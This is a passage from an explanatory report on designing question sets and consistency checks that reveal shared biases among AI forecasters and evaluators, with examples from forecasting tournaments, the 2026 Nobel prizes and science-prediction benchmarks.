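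Even good cruxes may leave much of a disagreement unresolved. The institute found that most of the dispute did not come from different expectations for the years before 2030. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of how the arrival of humans had driven other species extinct. Resolving a question about 2030 doesn't directly test either view. But AI risk by 2100 is an extreme case, and the premises that matter for a bill or a merger usually resolve within months.

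The collaboration's failure to change minds isn't unusual either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and found that about 34 percent reported a change in beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

For a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts draw simple networks of events that would change one another's probabilities. Metaculus then opened some of the questions to the public in its own *Conditional Trees* (2024). Visitors could forecast whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They could also forecast four earlier events and say how each would change their answer to the population question. A researcher could ask AI evaluators hundreds of such conditional questions at little cost.

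### What explanations reveal about human forecasters

Some ways of arguing are associated with better forecasts. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used programs to score 27,507 explanations by 485 people in a tournament from 2019. It compared each forecast with the consensus on the same question and day, so people gained nothing by choosing easy questions.

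More accurate forecasters referred more often to similar past cases (correlation 0.18) and gave more space to opposing views (0.20). In the Good Judgment Project, these correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variance in accuracy between forecasters, and one of 0.32 for about 10 percent.

Forecasters' own accounts of their methods were less informative. In one year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered similar past cases. Their ticks correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores. If the same is true of models, labelling their traces may work better than asking them which kind of argument they used.

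These correlations describe forecasters, so they don't show that a particular argument was right. Superforecasters, for example, had training and worked in teams, which affected both their accuracy and how they wrote.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) used programs to tell the 500 best forecasters on a public forecasting site from the 500 worst by their writing alone. The programs were right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best forecasters made uncertain statements more often than the worst. But in a separate set of earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts, an analyst's more accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements.

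Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters express more doubt overall, but that each is more likely to be right when they feel sure. The two findings come from different fields, so this is only a hypothesis. Still, a cluster of cautious arguments could have a good record simply because good forecasters write them. Researchers who score arguments therefore have to adjust for who made them, which is what the model effect in the earlier equation is for.

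AI models can now identify a wider range of patterns in such explanations. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports causal reasoning in 77 percent of explanations from forecasting tournaments, but statistical reasoning in only 19 percent. Nearly all explanations are consistent with their forecasts, so checking for this consistency would do little to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

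### The same test on language models

*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to comparing shared and different arguments. It finds that committees of language models tend to score higher on FutureX-Past, a set of past forecasting questions, when their members reason differently. The score correlated with disagreement at 0.21 and with consensus at −0.28, and each correlation kept its sign in all seven groups of the study's data.

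On a second set, BTF-v3, where the answers are probabilities, the correlation with disagreement was close to zero. According to the paper, this is because a committee's forecast there is the median of its members' forecasts, which removes the effect of disagreement. On FutureX-Past, the committee has to choose among competing answers, so a different view can change the result. The study compares whole committees, so it doesn't show whether an agreed forecast of 80 percent comes true more often when the members have different arguments.

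No published study seems to have run the full procedure on language models, which involves grouping the traces before the outcome, dividing the agreed forecasts by argument, and comparing how often the events happen in each group. *LLM-SoccerArena* has most of what this requires, including labelled explanations and match results, but it covers only 104 matches. Even if the models had agreed on every match and shared an argument on exactly half, the standard error of the gap between the groups would be about 8 points, twice that in the invented example.

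## Designing question sets that expose different blind spots

Popular forecasting questions tend to be alike. They attract traders and readers because they are in the news, have a deadline within months and concern something that might change. They therefore usually have a market price and hundreds of articles about them, and "yes" usually means a change. A random sample of such questions mostly shows how well models forecast when they have market prices and extensive news coverage to draw on.

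Suppose a researcher samples 400 popular questions, and only 20 of them concern thinly reported topics. If all five models on a panel are 20 percentage points too high on those 20 questions and accurate on the rest, the average signed error over the whole set is one point, which is too small to notice. Analyzing the 20 questions separately wouldn't be enough either, since detecting a bias of that size takes about 33 questions.

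If well-reported questions nearly always have a market price and a short deadline, good results on a larger sample of the same kind also can't show whether the models depend on the reporting, the price or the deadline.

### One block for each suspected fault

A researcher can instead list the faults the models might share and write a block of questions for each. The researcher also writes down in advance which outcomes to expect if the models' agreement reflects insight and which to expect if it reflects bias.

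| Block | Expected under shared insight | Expected under shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| With and without a market price | Agreed forecasts match the outcomes in both groups | They match only where the models could see a price |
| Heavily and thinly reported topics | Models stay closer to the base rate on thinly reported topics, and both groups are calibrated | Models are just as confident on thinly reported topics, and outcomes don't justify it |
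| Base rate and current news point in opposite directions | The average error is zero whichever way the news points | Forecasts err towards the news (or towards the base rate, if the models ignore the news) |
| Short and long horizons | Forecasts rise with the time allowed as fast as the share of events that happen | Forecasts hardly depend on the deadline, so they are too high for short horizons and too low for long ones |
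| Rare events | Of events given 2 percent, about 2 percent happen | Of events given 2 percent, 6 percent happen, or almost none |
| Conditional questions | Where the condition comes true, events happen as often as forecast | Forecasts stay too close to those the models give without the condition |

One question can belong to several blocks. Suppose half of 520 questions have a market price, and half of the questions in each group concern thinly reported topics. Both comparisons can then use all 520 questions, which is about enough to detect a 10-point difference in average signed error between two halves. Perfect balance is rarely possible because hardly anyone trades on thinly reported topics. But the researcher can get closer to it by writing questions without a market on well-reported topics, or by hiding the price on some of the well-reported questions that have one.

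As with matching, the researcher has to classify the questions in advance, using written rules such as "fewer than ten articles in the past month counts as thinly reported".

The block on rare events takes the longest to give useful results, because distinguishing a true rate of 6 percent from a forecast of 2 percent takes about 140 independent questions, nearly all of which will resolve to no.

Long-horizon questions are even harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes two AI forecasters giving 7 and 8.8 percent on a question that nobody can check until 2040. Researchers can at least ask such questions with several deadlines and test whether the answers are consistent. If a model gives an event a 10 percent chance within one year, and its forecast assumes a constant annual risk, it should give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, for five years. If five models all give 10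 percent for one year and 15 percent for five, either their forecasts assume that the risk falls sharply or they don't account for the longer period.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, and it can be scored only if the condition is met. If the conditions have a 20 percent chance on average, only about 100 of 500 questions can be scored.

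Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts it quotes expected gradual improvement, and the institute was preparing a new test.

Models are likely to confuse what a condition indicates with what it causes. Suppose a question asks how likely a recession is if the central bank cuts interest rates at an emergency meeting. A cut is meant to help the economy, but central banks hold emergency meetings when something has gone badly wrong, so the condition should raise the forecast. A model that considers only the effect of the cut will lower it. If five models make this mistake, they will agree, and their explanations will sound sensible. A good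 block of questions therefore includes conditions that are symptoms of trouble as well as conditions that cause it.

Outcomes can't test causal forecasts directly, since nobody sees what would have happened without the cut. The institute gets around this by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. It isn't yet clear how well skill at a game predicts skill in the real world.

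### Eight wordings of one question

The directional biases described earlier, such as saying yes too often or favouring good outcomes, are hard to separate because most questions combine them in the same way. Question writers can separate them with crossed wordings, which cover every combination for a single event.

In this invented example, a temporary cut in fuel tax expires on 31 December unless parliament extends it. "Yes" can mean that the cut is still in force or that it has expired. Either outcome can be described as a change or as the status quo, because extending the cut requires a new law but keeps the price at the pump the same. The prompt also names the reader as either a drivers' association, which wants the extension, or a climate group, which doesn't. These three choices give eight versions of the question. All eight have the same background text and are resolved by the official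 tax rate on 2 January.

| Question | Yes would mean | Forecast if yes is good for the reader | Forecast if yes is bad for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament change the law so that the reduced rate applies on 2 January? | Extension, worded as a change | 64% | 58% |
| Will the reduced rate stay in place on 2 January? | Extension, worded as the status quo | 72% | 66% |
| Will the tax go back up to the full rate by 2 January? | Expiry, worded as a change | 44% | 38% |
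| Will the law stay as it is, so that the full rate applies on 2 January? | Expiry, worded as the status quo | 52% | 46% |

A model without these biases would give the same number in the first two rows and 100 minus that number in the last two. These eight forecasts yield four results.

- **Lean towards yes:** the average of all eight is 55 percent. It should be 50, because the chances of extension and expiry add up to 100. The model adds 5 points to whatever the question names.
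- **Good or bad outcome:** the averages are 58 percent when yes is good for the reader and 52 when it is bad. Half the difference is 3 points in favour of good outcomes.
- **Change or status quo:** the averages are 51 percent for change and 59 for the status quo. Half the difference is 4 points in favour of the status quo.
- **Chance of an extension:** the extension questions average 65 percent and the expiry questions 45. Adding half the difference to 50 gives 60 percent, the model's forecast with the three leans removed.

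Whatever parliament does, four versions resolve to yes and four to no, so the lean towards yes produces an average signed error of exactly 5 points. If the lean varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 30 crossed questions are enough to detect it, compared with about 520 ordinary ones. If all five models on a panel show the same lean, the researcher has found a shared bias before any question has resolved.

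The 60 percent forecast still needs testing against outcomes. If all the models share the false assumption that parliament always extends such laws, that mistake will affect their answers to every wording. Crossed wordings can't reveal hedging towards 50 percent either.

Naming a reader shows only whether a model favours what its reader wants. Testing for a preference for news that nearly everyone would welcome requires different events, such as recoveries and epidemics. Each version needs a fresh session and the same saved documents. A model that searches for "fuel tax increase" will find different articles from one that searches for "tax cut extension", so the difference between its forecasts would partly reflect the articles.

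### Checks across related questions

Crossed wordings are one kind of consistency check, which compares forecasts that have to fit together whatever happens. Other checks use questions about different but related events:

- An event can't be more likely by March than by June.
- The chances of all the candidates for a single post can't add up to more than 100 percent.
- The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second if the first happens.

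Paleka and other colleagues have worked on a family of such checks for AI forecasters. One of their measures is the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistent forecasts. In a simple version, a model gives 60 percent both to an event and to its opposite. Betting at those forecasts, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the model both tickets collects $1.20, pays out a dollar, and keeps 20 cents whatever happens.

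For a panel, it matters most whether the models fail in the same direction. Suppose five models all give a 50 percent chance that a strike will end by March and a 45 percent chance that it will end by June. All five have made the same mistake, since the June probability cannot be lower than the March one, and the researcher can see this months before the strike ends. If two models had failed this check and the other three had failed different ones, noise would be a more likely explanation.

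Like the scores in OptimismBench, a failed consistency check doesn't show which forecast is wrong, so these checks are most useful for deciding where to look. If the panel fails mostly on long horizons, the set should include more long-horizon questions. Related questions should again be asked in separate sessions.

### The Nobel prizes of October 2026

It is hard to identify a blind spot from a few surprising outcomes, as one case shows. Shortly before the 2026 Nobel announcements, the German broadcaster DW asked nine chatbots who would win. DW's *Em quem os chats de IA apostam para o Prêmio Nobel?* (2026) lists their picks, and CityNews' *A list of this year’s Nobel Prize winners* (2026) lists the results.

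| Prize | Most common pick | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Research on GLP-1, the hormone behind drugs such as Ozempic (6 chatbots) | Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel, for controlling brain cells with light |
| Physics | Nicola Spaldin (4) | Francis Halzen |
| Chemistry | David Liu (5) | Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai |
| Literature | Can Xue (5) | Anne Carson |
| Peace | No agreement | Navi Pillay |

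The chatbots' favourite lost in all four categories that had one. In medicine, five chatbots named the same three scientists, and one called them the safest bet in years. According to DW, the models often relied on the same public clues, including citation counts, earlier awards, press reports and lists of predictions. The four losses could easily be chance, although they look like shared bias. All four favourites would lose 32 percent of the time if each had a 25 percent chance of winning, but only 2.6 percent of the time if each had a 60 percent chance. The published picks don't include probabilities, so nobody can tell which figure is closer to the chatbots' confidence.

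Specialised forecasting systems also had trouble. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that for physics and peace, none of the forecasters they compared did better than a baseline that made no forecast. But their own system listed each of the two laureates in one of its three runs.

Bettors did no better on the peace prize. The Daily Beast's *Trump Ally Nemesis Is Favorite for Nobel Peace Prize* (2026) gives the leading prices on Kalshi as 14 percent for Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, 13 for Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms and 10 for Doctors Without Borders. Bloomberg's *Nobel Peace Prize bets for Russian dissident’s widow surge on Polymarket* (2026) reports that Yulia Navalnaya's price on Polymarket rose as high as 65.5 percent in the last hours, but she did not win. Traders may have suspected a leak, since there probably was one in 2025. SlashGear's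 *2025 Nobel Prize Hit By Suspected Cyber Crime According To Norwegian Officials* (2025) reports that the price of that year's winner, María Corina Machado, rose from about 3.75 percent to nearly 73 percent overnight. If Navalnaya had won, any model that looked up her price would have found the answer, so forecasts of prizes should close well before the announcement.

Giving the eventual winner a low probability can be correct. If 50 people each have a 2 percent chance of winning, a perfect forecaster gives each of them 2 percent, whoever wins. The forecasters would have a blind spot if they were too sure that the winner was on their list.

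To test for a shared blind spot, a researcher could ask each model to list ten possible winners for each prize, with a probability for each name and for none of them winning. Suppose five models all put the chance of an unlisted winner at 20 percent. About 20 unlisted winners in 100 prizes would match that estimate, while 60 would mean the models share a blind spot. A single unlisted winner fits either case. Physics and peace also stand out only because the forecasts for them went badly, and choosing them afterwards makes the pattern look stronger than it is. There are only six Nobel announcements a year, so the test would have to include other science and literature prizes.

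The economics prize, by contrast, shows that public clues can point to a winner. Before the announcement, David Pendlebury of the data company Clarivate called Michael Woodford a serious candidate, partly because the committee tends to honour work 20 to 25 years after publication and Woodford's main book dates from 2003. Woodford shared the prize with Robert Hall. But AFP's *Dernier Nobel de la saison* (2026), which quotes Pendlebury, also quotes another expert who named many other economists, and when experts name enough candidates, one of them will often be right.

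Ariel Pakes, Susan Athey and Robert Barro led Kalshi's market on the same prize. The market had attracted only about 11,000 dollars in trades by 6 October, and small bets moved the price a lot, according to Planet Money's *Who will win the 2026 Nobel Prize in economics?* (2026). A question set with a block of questions on market prices should record the trading volume, because a price that small bets can move is hardly a crowd forecast. High volume doesn't guarantee one either, since the peace market had attracted about 30 million dollars.

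### Questions closer to reviewing

People mostly use AI evaluators to grade answers, review papers and compare methods, not to predict who will win a Nobel Prize. Some science questions are closer to that work and still have answers the models can't have seen. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) collects laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and hides each result until a model has committed to a prediction. Such questions don't require a long wait, but they are less useful if results leak to the models before they predict.

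Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach to a problem from four options 79 percent of the time. But it was right only 49 percent of the time about whether a specific advance would happen by a certain date, and none of the six models exceeded 53 percent. These figures cover advances made after each model's training data ended. They combine original and negated versions of the questions, a simple form of crossed wording, so a model gains nothing by always answering no.

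Some of the yes-or-no questions depend on fine details. One asked whether researchers would show that a certain type of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without some of their side effects. Another asked about the same type of drug, but without the stronger painkilling effect. GPT-5.4 answered no for the first outcome, which happened, and yes for the second, which didn't. A model could get such questions wrong and still have a good sense of where a field is going.

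All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by 5 to 36 months on average. The choice of questions explains at least part of this apparent shared bias, because the test included only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose ten advances are each equally likely to arrive in any year from 2025 to 2034. A sensible forecaster would name a date around 2030 for all of them, and would look years too late on a test that includes only the advances that have already arrived. A fair test would also include questions about advances that haven't happened yet.

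### Whether the findings carry over to grading

A forecaster has to deal with missing information and luck, whereas a grader can usually read the whole essay or proof. Two models could therefore make the same mistakes when forecasting elections but quite different ones when grading essays.

There is some direct evidence that recognising a change and predicting it are different skills. In *RAP*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a research topic's share of the papers in its field had risen over the past six months, or would rise over the next six. The questions covered the same changes before and after they happened. When the change had already happened, letting GPT-6 Sol search the literature raised its accuracy from 52 to about 73 percent. For forecasts, search helped models little or made them worse. A model that is good at recognising a change may be poor at predicting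 it, and agreement among models on one task is weak evidence that they will agree on the other.

In the same study, two models and two researchers sorted 100 papers by topic, a task similar to grading. The two models' labels overlapped on 92 percent of the papers, but they overlapped with one researcher's labels on only about 78 percent and with the other's on about 63 percent. The models may have been more careful than the researchers, or they may have shared a habit, and no later event will show which labels were right.

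*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 500 tasks about the direction of AI research, such as choosing which approach would gain momentum. The agents sometimes cited relevant evidence but drew a conclusion about the wrong research problem. A reviewer who checked only the citations would have missed this error. The study scores how persuasive an answer is separately from how well it matches later developments, and studies of AI reviewers could do the same.

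Biases that come from the form of a question seem more likely to carry over to grading than mistakes about a subject. A model that says yes too often might also be too lenient when asked whether an essay meets a standard, while a false belief about parliament wouldn't affect that judgment. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, but many grading tasks call for a score or a ranking.

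The best way to find out whether findings from forecasting apply to grading is to test the same models on both. With ten models, a researcher can compare 45 pairs, measuring how similar each pair's errors are on forecasts and on grading tasks with a reliable answer key. If the pairs with the most similar errors on forecasts also have the most similar errors on grading, the findings carry over, at least for those tasks.

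Some items can pair a model's judgment of a piece of work with a forecast about it. A researcher could give each model a new paper and ask for a review score, then ask in a separate session for the chance that a planned replication will confirm the main result. Similar pairs could cover whether a new method will beat the current best on a named test, or whether programmers will undo a code change within 90 days. If five models give one paper high marks and it fails to replicate, that is weak evidence against their reviews, but the same pattern over 100 papers would be a reason to distrust them.

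### Fast answers, clear rules and fair selection

Every question set involves a compromise between speed and variety. Chen and colleagues have a program that reads 125 news websites a day and writes questions that resolve the next day. This favours subjects with results published daily, such as sports, prices and air quality. Questions about courts, parliaments and laboratories take longer to resolve. It is reasonable to use fast questions to find suspicious patterns and to start the slow ones at the same time, since their answers will arrive later without further work.

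Unclear rules for resolving questions create errors that look like shared bias. In Wu and colleagues' RAP test, some papers belong to two topics. When these papers counted fully towards both topics instead of half towards each, the answer changed for 9.1 percent of the questions about whether a topic's share had risen. Suppose a panel of models gives many events a 90 percent chance, and 90 percent of them happen, but unclear rules reverse 9 percent of the recorded answers. The recorded rate will be 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 83 percent, so well-calibrated models will all seem overconfident by 7 points. To avoid this, two people can independently apply the rules to a trial set of past events and rewrite any question on which they disagree.

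Choosing questions because the models agree on them can also be misleading. Suppose every event in a set has a 60 percent chance, and two models each say either 80 or 40 percent at random, independently of each other, so neither is biased on average. On a quarter of the questions both say 80 percent, and only 60 percent of those events happen. A researcher who studies only those questions will find a shared bias of 20 points, although the models' errors are independent. Asking the models again and scoring only the new answers removes the problem if the errors change from run to run, but not if each model repeats its own errors. It is safer to choose questions by their features before any model answers, and to keep those on which the models disagree.

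Choosing questions because a model fails on them has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues' program can also learn which kinds of question its forecaster gets wrong and write more of them. For a weightlifting final, it asked for the winner's total in kilograms instead of who would win. Accuracy fell from 60 to 53 percent on the new questions. The forecaster's confidence still separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as before, so the questions weren't coin flips. But Chen and colleagues warn that an error may only reflect an event's natural uncertainty. A set like this can show where one model is weak, but not how often that weakness matters on ordinary questions. It also puts that model at a disadvantage against the others on the panel, because nobody has looked for their weaknesses.
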